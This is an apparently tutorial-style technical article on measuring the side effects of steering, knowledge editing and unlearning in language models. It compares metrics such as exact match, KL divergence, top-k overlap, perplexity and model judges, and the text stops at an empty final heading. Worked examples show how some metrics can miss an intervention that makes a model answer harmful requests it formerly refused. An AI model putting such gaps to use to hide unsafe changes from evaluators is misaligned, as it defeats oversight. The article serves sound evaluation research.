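# Choosing reference distributions for measuring the collateral effects of model edits

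## Steering, editing and unlearning, and what counts as a collateral effect

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training one from scratch is slow and expensive, so developers who want to alter a finished model usually look for a cheaper method. Steering changes the model's behavior while the model runs, knowledge editing rewrites a stored fact, and unlearning removes a body of material or an ability. All three are called interventions. An intervention turns the original model into the changed model.

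Every intervention has a target, which is the fact, topic or behavior it should change. A collateral effect is any other change that the target does not imply. An intervention with high specificity, which editing researchers also call locality, leaves everything except its target unchanged. A model accepts far more prompts than anyone could run, so researchers compare the original and changed models on a sample of prompts or texts and generalize from the results. The reference distribution is the population from which they draw that sample, and the same changed model can look intact on one distribution and damaged on another.

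### Three kinds of intervention

Steering changes activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations at one layer, and added a multiple of that difference while the model processed new text. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. A common method now takes the difference between average activations over two groups of examples, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. The weights never change, and removing the vector restores the original model. However, the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activations it is added to, so it may have little effect on one kind of text and a large effect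 on another.

Knowledge editing changes the weights so that a particular fact comes out differently. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated one weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer as a lookup table. A vector $k_*$ standing for the subject, say the Space Needle, goes in, and a vector carrying stored properties of that subject comes out. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, and then updates the matrix:

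$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Here $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and what $W$ returned before, and $C$ summarizes the inputs that the matrix normally receives. The update stores the new association while changing the matrix's outputs for those usual inputs as little as possible. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text, so the method uses Wikipedia as a reference distribution before anyone evaluates the result. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to thousands of facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, spreads the change over a range of layers, six in GPT-J.

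Unlearning starts from a forget set, which contains data the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making its text less and less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of unwanted output and compares the model with the original model throughout. The NPO formula in *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) flattens out once a text has become much less likely than it was originally, so NPO pushes its likelihood down less strongly, while gradient ascent would keep pushing.

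Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) perturbs activations instead. Following the account in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), training pushes the activations on forget text toward a fixed random vector $c\mathbf{u}$ and pulls the activations on retain text back to their original values. With $h$ and $h'$ for the activations of the original and changed models, the loss is

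$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \|h'(x) - c\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \|h'(x) - h(x)\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain text gets. RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which pairs unlearning with a set of test questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version of that work used a closely related method and took WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, as its retain set. The researchers had also gathered retain texts close to the hazardous subjects, but unlearning worked better when the retain text had little in common with the forget text, since related text risked teaching the lost material back. The training objective therefore protects general encyclopedia prose. It gives no special protection to harmless virology.

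### Prompts, distance and verdict

A test for collateral change can take the same form whichever intervention came before it:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\; d\big(f(x), f'(x)\big)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the original model, $f'$ is the changed model, and $x$ is a prompt from the reference distribution $D$. The function $d$ gives the distance between the two models' outputs on that prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines specificity on a single prompt in this way, as the deviation between behavior before and after the edit. A tester has to choose the prompts, the distance, and the rule that combines the distances into one verdict. The distance can be as coarse as whether the top answer changed or as fine as KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. The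 rule can be an average, the worst case, or a count of prompts whose distance exceeds some threshold.

Many editing tests don't use the original model $f$ and instead compare the changed model's answers with answers stored in a dataset. Liu and colleagues checked how well the stored answers match the original model's. Before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the stored answers on only about 33% of 2,000 specificity questions from zsRE, a widely used question-answering dataset. On the other two thirds, a wrong answer after an edit is not evidence against the edit.

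Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open-weight models toward about fifty behaviors, one at a time, and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviors, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Their reference distribution consisted of 96 prompts, sixteen from each of six settings, including coding problems, emotional complaints and borderline-harmful requests. They measured distance as the slope of the score as steering grew stronger, averaged the slopes over all 96 prompts, and tested whether the average differed from zero. The results suggest that steering normally has collateral effects. Between 33% and 50% of the behavior pairs showed a significant effect, with a median shift of 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007.

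Ong and colleagues used six settings because a side effect can show up only where the affected behavior can occur. Adding more coding problems, for example, will not reveal that a model has stopped refusing dangerous requests. Meng and colleagues noticed something similar with edited facts. Unrelated facts drawn at random are "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because errors mostly spill over onto neighboring subjects. Even when the settings are well chosen, averaging across them can hide side effects. In the steering experiment, a change that occurs only on borderline-harmful prompts enters the pooled average at a sixth of its size. Slopes can also be positive or negative, so the average can be near zero when a behavior rises in one setting and falls in another.

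### When the answer ought to change

The formula counts every difference as damage. For edits that is often wrong, because facts hang together. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that an edit implies its ripple effects, and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. One of their examples adds a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to the family of the musician Prince. Several answers should then change:

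- Carminowe's siblings should include Prince (logical generalization).
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's, and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should include Carminowe, because the founder was Prince (two forms of compositionality).
- The same new sibling should appear when the question uses the name Prince Roger Nelson (subject aliasing).

Other answers should stay. Tyka Nelson remains Prince's sibling (preservation), and Prince's mother is the same person as before (relation specificity).

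On the questions in the bulleted list, a distance of zero from the original model is a failure, but an edit that alters one sentence and none of its consequences would get a perfect score by that measure. Cohen and colleagues found edits of that kind. They read 200 wrong answers that GPT-2 gave after ROME edits. The model repeated the old answer in 27% of them, abstained with phrases like "a mystery" in 31%, and made a new error in 42%. A comparison with the original model would flag the abstentions and new errors but miss the repeated answers.

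So a tester has to sort the prompts before measuring anything. Implied facts go into a separate test with their new answers as the standard, and only the remaining prompts belong in $D$. This sorting is hard. RippleEdits covers facts within two steps of the edit in a graph of linked facts, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not check distant ones, such as whether editing the capital of France disturbs the population of Poland. They also see no clear way to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. For false edits, which researchers often use because the model cannot already believe them, there may be no correct answer. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, most people would say that the Mona Lisa goes with it, but it is unclear whether the building is still a former palace of the French kings.

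### The original model or a retrained one

In unlearning, the changed model can be compared with the original model or with a retrained model, which is trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Lee and colleagues use the retrained model to describe the ideal, in which the changed model behaves like the retrained one on any corpus and by any metric. The choice affects what counts as collateral damage. Suppose the forget set is the archive of a local newspaper. A model that never read the archive would also know less about the town, so the same loss in the changed model is collateral damage relative to the original but expected relative to the retrained model.

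For a question outside the forget set that the original model answered correctly, the verdicts come out as follows.

| Retrained model | Changed model | Verdict against the original | Verdict against the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Collateral damage | Collateral damage |
| Wrong | Wrong | Collateral damage | No fault |
| Wrong | Correct | No fault | Unlearning incomplete |

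Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, base their measurements on this separation. They use image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain, and count a loss as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it. When they deleted the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits that the network represented as most similar to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining, so there was damage near the forget set even under the more lenient baseline.

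On the forget set, the changed model should be far from the original model and close to the retrained one. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show that a method can achieve the first and still end up very far from the retrained model. In one example from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, they asked for the profession of an author's father. Models not trained on the answer gave plausible ones, such as dermatologist, videographer and photographer. After gradient ascent, the changed model no longer gave the old answer but repeated the word "narratives" over and over, which a model that had never seen the answer would not do. None of the five unlearning methods they tested came as close to a retrained model as two retrained models with different random seeds came to each other. With gradient ascent, the distance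 from the retrained model grew as unlearning continued.

The retrained baseline is mostly unavailable for large language models. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that full retraining is generally infeasible at that scale, and that outside auditors lack access to the training data anyway. Retrained models also differ from one another. Three that Cho and colleagues trained, differing only in random seed, gave the videographer answer negative log-probabilities of 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4 (higher means less likely), so any distance measured from a single retrained model includes some of this noise.

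The better baseline probably depends on why someone wants the material gone. Someone making a privacy or copyright request wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, which is exactly what the retrained model does. For hazardous knowledge, *The WMDP Benchmark* aims for a model that cannot help synthesize anthrax but can still help culture yeast. Losing the help with yeast hurts a biologist even if retraining would have lost it too, so the original model is the more useful baseline, provided that the tester keeps the target and its implications out of $D$. The original model is also the more useful baseline for steering and editing, which have no forget set to leave out of retraining.

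### One edit on three prompt sets

In a made-up example, a developer edits a medical assistant to give the maximum daily dose of zelparine, an imaginary drug, as 60 mg instead of 40 mg. Zelparine comes in 20 mg tablets, so the maximum number of tablets a day should also change, from two to three. This second change is a ripple effect, and the developer leaves questions about such effects out of the test. For each question in the test, the distance is 1 if the original and edited models' answers differ in substance and 0 if they do not. The developer rejects the edit if the average distance exceeds 1%.

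| Prompt set | Prompts | Changed answers | Average distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions from the web | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | Pass |
| Maximum doses of other drugs | 200 | 46 | 23% | Fail |
| Harmful requests that the original model refused | 100 | 3 | 3% | Fail |

Every row uses the same edit, distance and threshold. On the web questions, the edit looks nearly perfect. On the dose questions, the edited model now gives the 60 mg figure for drugs for which it could be lethal. The model also now answers three harmful requests unrelated to doses, which no prompt in the other two sets could have revealed. Merging the sets would not have helped the developer, because the edit passes with 54 changed answers in 10,300 prompts (0.52%).

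## Measuring the change on a single prompt

Counting answers that differ in substance, as in the zelparine example, is too inexact for a real test. Researchers compare the changed model's answer with a stored one, compare the original and changed models' probabilities for the next token, or have a third model read the answers. These rules can give different results for the same edit on the same prompts. In the formulas below, $p$ is the original model's probability distribution over the next token and $p'$ is the changed model's.

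### Matching a stored answer

The simplest rule takes a question $x$ with a stored answer $y$ and scores

$$\mathbf{1}\big[f'(x) = y\big]$$

which is 1 if the changed model produces exactly the stored string and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues show how harsh this is. Even on the third of zsRE questions where Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the stored answer, it produced the exact string just 0.5% of the time before any edit, because the right answer in other words counts as wrong.

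A gentler version gives credit token by token. It relies on teacher forcing: the tester feeds the model the stored answer and records which token the model ranks first at each step, whatever it would have written on its own. For an answer of $m$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v p'(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\big]$$

This rule is too lenient. The unedited model scored 40.6% on the questions where it agreed with the stored answer and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depends on whether the model has learned the fact. A model given "Massachusetts" as the start of an answer will probably predict "Institute" next, whoever the question is about.

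One repair is to count a loss only where the original model was right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, do this for a set $C$ of facts that an edit should leave alone:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j)=y_j \text{ and } f'(x_j)\neq y_j\big]$$

Five editing methods averaged about 65% on this measure when applied to GPT-J and tested on RippleEdits. The loss rate among facts GPT-J originally got right is at least that high, since $C$ also includes facts it got wrong before the edit.

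### Preferring the old answer to the new one

Another common rule compares two candidate answers under the changed model:

$$\mathbf{1}\big[P'(y_{\text{old}} \mid x) > P'(y_{\text{new}} \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer for where Watts Humphrey works from the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A neighborhood prompt asks the same about Mike, who is also at IIT. The edit passes if the edited model still assigns a higher probability to IIT than to MIT for Mike.

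The rule detects only a shift toward the edit's new answer. If the model now places Mike at Purdue, the edit still passes as long as Illinois remains more likely than Massachusetts. A pass also doesn't show that the model ever knew the answer. When Liu and colleagues applied the rule to Multi-CounterFact (MCF), a dataset of deliberately false edits, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct passed 81.2% of the questions on which its own answer differed from the stored one.

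Changes are usually toward some third answer. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their own fine-tuning method and tested the model on unrelated facts from CounterFact, the dataset behind MCF. The model's top-ranked token changed in 55% of cases. In 12% it became a token from the edit's new answer, and in 43% something else. On zsRE, 13.5% of top-ranked tokens changed, almost none of them toward the new answer. A preference test can miss many of these changes.

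### KL divergence and top-k overlap

Pass-or-fail rules can also hide differences between interventions. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing a model's moral judgments, first used the standard match-based locality score from a popular editing library and got identical values for every comparison. Switching to the absolute difference between token probabilities revealed differences between the editing methods.

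KL divergence extends that idea to every token the model could produce next:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

For each token $v$, KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the original model to its probability under the edited model. It then averages these logarithms, weighted by the original model's probabilities. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Liu and colleagues compute it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. CounterFact+ applies KL divergence to prompts near an edited fact.

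*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that for small interventions, KL grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a weak steering vector roughly quadruples the KL. The paper therefore uses the square root of KL to estimate effects between two measured strengths.

Top-k overlap is easier to read. If $S_k$ and $S'_k$ are the $k$ likeliest next tokens under the original and changed models, then

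$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}$$

With $k = 1$, averaging gives the share of prompts whose top token stayed the same, which is close to counting answer flips. Larger values of $k$ also capture changes among the next most likely tokens.

Agreement on the top tokens doesn't in general limit how far the distributions can diverge where it matters most for generation, contrary to what Liu and colleagues argue, because the overlap ignores how probable each token is. Suppose a model meets a harmful request and gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.95, the first word of a helpful answer 0.04, and everything else 0.01 in total. After steering, these probabilities are 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01. The ranking is unchanged, so the overlap can be 100% at every $k$, and a tester who always takes the most likely token sees a refusal both times. KL is about 0.42 nats. A user whose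 replies are randomly sampled now gets the helpful opening 44% of the time instead of 4%.

### How the measures compare on the same edits

Liu and colleagues compared the measures by controlling how hard an editing method tried to preserve other facts. MEMIT chooses its weight change $\Delta$ by minimizing

$$\sum_{i \in \text{edits}} \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{other facts}} \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

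The first sum pulls the matrix's output for each edited subject $k_i$ toward the new output $m_i$. The second penalizes any change in the matrix's output for other subjects, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The experiment made 2,000 MCF edits at once in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, varied $\lambda$ ten-thousandfold, and tested the model on questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

| Preservation strength $\lambda$ | Exact match | Old answer preferred | KL (nats) | Top-10 overlap |
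|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 93.7% |
| 150,000 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 0.127 | 83.2% |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 73.8% |
| 1,500 | 23.1% | 87.2% | 0.539 | 71.2% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 70.8% |

Exact match was higher after every set of edits than before editing, so by that measure there was no damage. The preference score moved by only 2.6 points across the range, while KL rose from 0.015 to 0.552.

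Preservation strength correlated weakly with exact match but strongly with the preference score, although Liu and colleagues call the accuracy scores weakly correlated with it. They use Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Exact match had a tau of 0.20, and the preference score had a tau of 0.87. On Llama, the differences in preference score between settings were small enough to be missed in a modest sample. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same score fell from 85.5% to 68.5% as preservation weakened and ranked the settings perfectly. KL was less reliable on Qwen with zsRE, where it dropped from 5.02 to 4.76 nats at the weakest preservation setting instead of rising.

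The choice of measure also changes how editing methods compare. AlphaEdit drops the penalty and restricts the update to directions that should leave preserved knowledge untouched. On MCF, its preference score is close to MEMIT's (87.2% against 87.7%), but its KL value is higher, at 0.63 nats against 0.43. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 200 sampled edit requests and got KL values of 0.62 and 0.43.

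An intervention that does nothing has a KL of zero, so a low KL is hard to interpret without the edit success rate. WISE, which stores edits in extra parameters, has a KL of only 0.09, although its preference score of 83.4% is worse than MEMIT's. But its edits succeeded just 18% of the time, compared with 97% for MEMIT.

Liu and colleagues then ranked ten methods for Llama and nine for each of the other two models, separately on MCF and zsRE. If specificity is partly a property of the method, the two rankings should be similar. The table gives Kendall's tau between them.

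| Measure | Llama-3-8B | GPT2-XL | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.43 |
| Preference on MCF, token match on zsRE | −0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| KL | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Top-10 overlap | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Rankings by KL mostly carry over from one dataset to the other, but rankings by accuracy hardly do. The row for preference and token match is a little unfair to accuracy because it compares two different scores, which could disagree for that reason alone. But exact match is the same score on both datasets, and its rankings still carry over poorly.

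Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure KL only at the last prompt token, which leaves out the rest of the answer and other valid continuations. They also acknowledge that they use preservation strength as a stand-in for true specificity, although $\lambda$ influences how much a model drifts but doesn't fully determine it. The experiment therefore shows that KL responds to a setting that ought to matter, but not that it tracks damage a user would notice. If an edit makes a model reply "Hugo Weaving" where it used to reply "The actor was Hugo Weaving", the first token changes and KL can be large, although the answer is the same.

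Similar average KL values can correspond to very different rates of changed answers. On MCF, the average KL was 0.43 nats and the top token changed on 23% of questions. On zsRE, the average was 0.45 nats and the top token changed on 44%. A KL threshold tuned on one set of prompts may therefore be far too loose or too strict on another.

### Where to measure KL

A language model produces a new distribution at every token, so a tester has to decide which ones to compare. Comparing distributions at the last prompt token requires no generated text, but it covers only the first token of the reply. Suppose both versions of the medical assistant begin "The maximum daily dose is", but one then gives 40 mg and the other 60 mg. KL at the last prompt token would be near zero, because the harmful change appears a few tokens later.

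Other changes do appear at the start of a reply. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) measured KL at each token of steered models' replies in *Steering Externalities* and found it concentrated in the first few tokens. A refusal is usually apparent from the opening words, so testing the start of the reply works better for refusals than for doses.

Teacher forcing lets a tester measure KL along a whole text. Jeong and colleagues divide this measurement into prompt KL and target KL. For a prompt of three tokens, $x_1, x_2, x_3$, followed by an answer of two, $y_1, y_2$, prompt KL covers the predictions of $x_2$ and $x_3$, and target KL covers the predictions of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The prediction of $y_1$ comes from the last prompt token, so the position that Liu and colleagues use falls under target KL.

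For prompts about the edited fact itself, target KL mixes the intended change with collateral change. Jeong and colleagues separate them with non-target KL. They remove the edit's answer token $a$ from both distributions, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they again sum to 1, and compare the results:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1-p(a)}, \qquad \text{non-target KL} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q')$$

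Suppose the original model, asked for the Space Needle's city, gives Seattle 0.80, Portland 0.16 and Paris 0.04, and an edit raises Paris to 0.88. If Seattle falls to 0.10 and Portland to 0.02, Seattle is still five times as likely as Portland. Non-target KL is therefore zero, and the full KL of 1.87 nats comes entirely from the intended change. If instead Seattle falls to 0.02 and Portland to 0.10, Paris is still at 0.88, but Portland is now five times as likely as Seattle. The full KL rises to 2.90 nats and non-target KL to 1.07.

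Jeong and colleagues' editing method, KLOD, penalizes prompt KL and non-target KL during training. The table compares it with LocFT-BF, a similar fine-tuning method without these penalties, after 3,000 CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All values are averages over tokens, so small changes at other tokens can dilute a large change at one.

| Text | Where KL is measured | KLOD | LocFT-BF |
|---|---|---|---|
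| Edited facts | Prompt | 0.031 | 2.697 |
| Edited facts | Answer, all tokens | 4.942 | 15.936 |
| Edited facts | Answer, new answer removed | 0.147 | 8.967 |
| Unrelated facts | Prompt | 0.135 | 2.481 |
| Unrelated facts | Answer, all tokens | 1.126 | 10.135 |

KLOD's values on edited facts are low partly because training pushed those same quantities down. The unrelated facts are a fairer test. On these, KL for the KLOD model is about eight times higher on the answers than on the prompts, and 55% of top-ranked tokens changed on the answers. The model would have looked nearly intact to someone who checked only the prompts.

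Teacher forcing also requires a choice of text. Jeong and colleagues use answers from the dataset. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of steering, uses answers that the original model wrote, which tests whether the changed model would still write them. The study also shows why a steering test should cover the reply as well as the prompt. Adding the steering vector only while Llama-3.1-8B processed the task left 58.9% of answers identical to the unsteered ones, but continuing to add it during the answer left only 17.2% identical.

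A tester can also let the changed model write freely and then check how likely its text is under the original model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this for the first 50 tokens of each steered reply:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

Here $y'$ is the steered reply, $T$ is the number of tokens scored, and a high $H$ means the original model assigns low probability to the text. $H$ is above zero even for a model's own text, so the study also computes it for the unsteered model's replies. The changed model's own text can contain behavior that does not appear in the original model's answers or the dataset's.

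### Which model comes first

KL depends on the order of the two distributions because it is an average weighted by the probabilities of the first. Tests of collateral effects usually put the original model first, as in Liu et al., Jeong et al., and Zhang's *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026).

This order gives little weight to behavior that the original model almost never showed. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of some dangerous output from 0.000001 to 0.05, and all other outputs shrink in proportion. With the original model first,

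$$0.000001\,\log\frac{0.000001}{0.05} + 0.999999\,\log\frac{0.999999}{0.95} \approx 0.05 \text{ nats}$$

With the changed model first,

$$0.05\,\log\frac{0.05}{0.000001} + 0.95\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.999999} \approx 0.49 \text{ nats}$$

The intervention has raised the output's frequency from one reply in a million to one in twenty. A tester with a threshold of 0.1 nats would accept the intervention using the first calculation and reject it using the second.

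KL in the usual order is also bounded. Every other output keeps 95% of its former probability, so the KL can't exceed $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.051 nats, however unlikely the new output was under the original model. If its original probability had been $10^{-20}$, KL with the original model first would still be 0.05, while KL with the changed model first would be 2.1. A symmetric measure doesn't solve the problem. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *All Quiet on the Neural Front* uses, compares each distribution with the average of the two and comes to about 0.02 nats in the original example, out of a maximum of 0.69.

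When a model loses a behavior, KL is instead larger with the original model first. If an output's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.000001, KL is 0.49 with the original model first and 0.05 with the changed model first. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) favors putting the original model first for this reason, since the main worry in fine-tuning is often that a model forgets what it could do. In training from human feedback, developers commonly put the changed model first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this heavily penalizes a model for giving substantial probability to text that the original model gave little probability.

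An intervention can both destroy old behavior and create new behavior, so a test for collateral effects should report KL in both directions. Over whole replies, the order also determines whose text the tester needs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f' \,\|\, f) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim f'}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p'(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})}{p(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})}\right]$$

The expectation is over replies from the changed model, so a tester can estimate it by sampling those replies and scoring each one with both models. In the example, a hundred samples would contain about five of the dangerous outputs, while a hundred replies from the original model would almost certainly contain none.

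### Judging free-form answers

Probabilities can't show whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. For that, researchers have people or, more often, another language model score the text. If $s$ is the judge's score, the change on a prompt is

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(x)}\,[s(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim f'(x)}\,[s(x,y')]$$

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) computes this difference for 23 steering, prompting and fine-tuning methods. A judge scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency and separately for relevance to the instruction, and a positive difference means the intervention made the replies worse. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the methods often still produced the target behavior, but relevance and fluency tended to fall more than with English prompts.

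A judge scores only the qualities it is told to score. A steered model that recommends the wrong dose in a fluent, relevant reply could get full marks for both fluency and relevance. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) avoids this problem by showing the judge the original and steered replies side by side and asking how the behavior changed. One of its categories covers replies that reach a different final action, such as not calling a tool, through confident reasoning with no sign of conflict.

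*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) cites earlier evidence that length and formatting can also sway a judge's verdict, and interventions can change both. In the study of open-ended generation, one way of steering a model toward compassion lengthened its replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. A judge who prefers long answers might rate the longer replies as more helpful.

Judged scores also vary from sample to sample, even when the model hasn't changed. To separate side effects from this noise, Ong and colleagues generated twenty replies per prompt for each steered behavior, four at each of five steering strengths. That is enough to estimate a broad shift in tone after averaging over many prompts, but detecting rare behavior on a single prompt takes more samples. Four samples have only a 19% chance of including an output with a probability of 0.05, while 45 samples raise that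 chance to 90%.

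## Generic text as the reference

Measuring the distances in the previous section requires prompts, and the easiest to obtain are generic text, meaning passages that testers collect without regard to the intervention. Popular sources are WikiText, the Pile (a large, mixed training corpus) and Alpaca (a collection of everyday instructions with answers). Tests on generic text are very good at detecting a broken model but much worse at detecting local damage.

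### How the test works

The tester draws passages from a corpus, cuts them to a fixed length and feeds each one to both models. With teacher forcing, a single pass gives a model's prediction at every token, so a 200-token passage yields about 200 comparisons. The tester can average the KL over all these positions, or check how well each model predicted the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity summarizes the second kind of result. For a text of $T$ tokens,

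$$\text{PPL}(f) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

and the two models' perplexities are related by

$$\log \text{PPL}(f') - \log \text{PPL}(f) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p'(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

The terms in the last sum can be negative, so better predictions on some tokens cancel worse ones on others. If an edit doubles the probability of the correct token at half the positions and halves it at the rest, perplexity stays the same even though every prediction has changed. KL terms are never negative, so they can't cancel in this way.

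Neither measure needs labeled answers, and both can detect small changes that would not affect a benchmark score. They also take little enough compute to run after every edit.

However, the size of the change depends on the corpus. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) measured a 13-billion-parameter model after pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. Raising the share of deleted weights from 10% to 60% multiplied perplexity by 2.0 on scientific papers, 2.4 on WikiText and 2.7 on tweets in African American English. Pruning is not an intervention in the sense used here, but the same problem applies to interventions. A tester who used only scientific papers would underestimate the harm to some users.

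### Perplexity as a collapse alarm

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, showed that a single ROME edit can severely damage a model. After they edited GPT-J to record that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, it produced incoherent text and did little better than guessing on standard tasks. Running those tasks after every edit would have taken too long, so they computed perplexity on 50 sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse.

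Each CounterFact edit was applied to its own fresh copy of the model. Of these edits, 77 were flagged for GPT-2-XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2-7B. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to about 184,000 and cut its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to zero. Earlier studies had probably missed these cases because they tested a sample of edits or averaged over all of them.

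The usual locality test also missed some harmful edits. One edit to GPT-2-XL changed the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It got a perfect locality score, but perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero on locality and left perplexity at 68. Yang and colleagues present both cases as failures of the locality test, but perplexity also failed in the Vanderbilt case because it did not detect that the model's output on an unrelated question had changed.

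The perplexity threshold of 1,000 also misses serious damage. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits in a row, Llama-2-7B's perplexity had risen from 37 to about 100, still far below the threshold. But its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, had dropped from 18.6% to 1.2%.

Perplexity can also detect damage that task scores miss. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) made 100 consecutive ROME edits and measured the perplexity of the edited model's own answers. Edits to the late layers severely damaged the model's ability to produce fluent text, but its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, stayed very high.

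Later work has mostly studied long sequences of edits. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with each of six methods. Most methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit lasted longest. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied MEMIT in rounds of 100 edits. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, held up for about ten rounds and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. Finding no damage after 500 edits is therefore weak evidence that the model will be intact after 2,000.

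Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation. A weight matrix can be split into independent mappings, each of which takes one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Here $v_i$ is the input direction, $u_i$ the output direction and $\sigma_i$ the strength of each mapping. Much of the model's general ability depends on a small number of strong mappings. Keeping only the strongest ones, up to 5% of the total strength, recovered about 63% of the original GLUE performance. Random noise of a fixed size did much more harm to strong mappings than to weak ones. Over the twenty rounds, MEMIT gradually rotated the strong directions until they were nearly at right angles to their original directions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of each update that affected these directions, editing remained stable for much longer, in some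 tests for up to 20,000 edits.

This probably explains why generic text works so well for detecting collapse. Almost any passage uses the strong mappings, so the choice of passages hardly matters. But an edit confined to the weak mappings could seriously damage the model's behavior on a few kinds of input while most passages showed no damage.

### Four checks on the same edits

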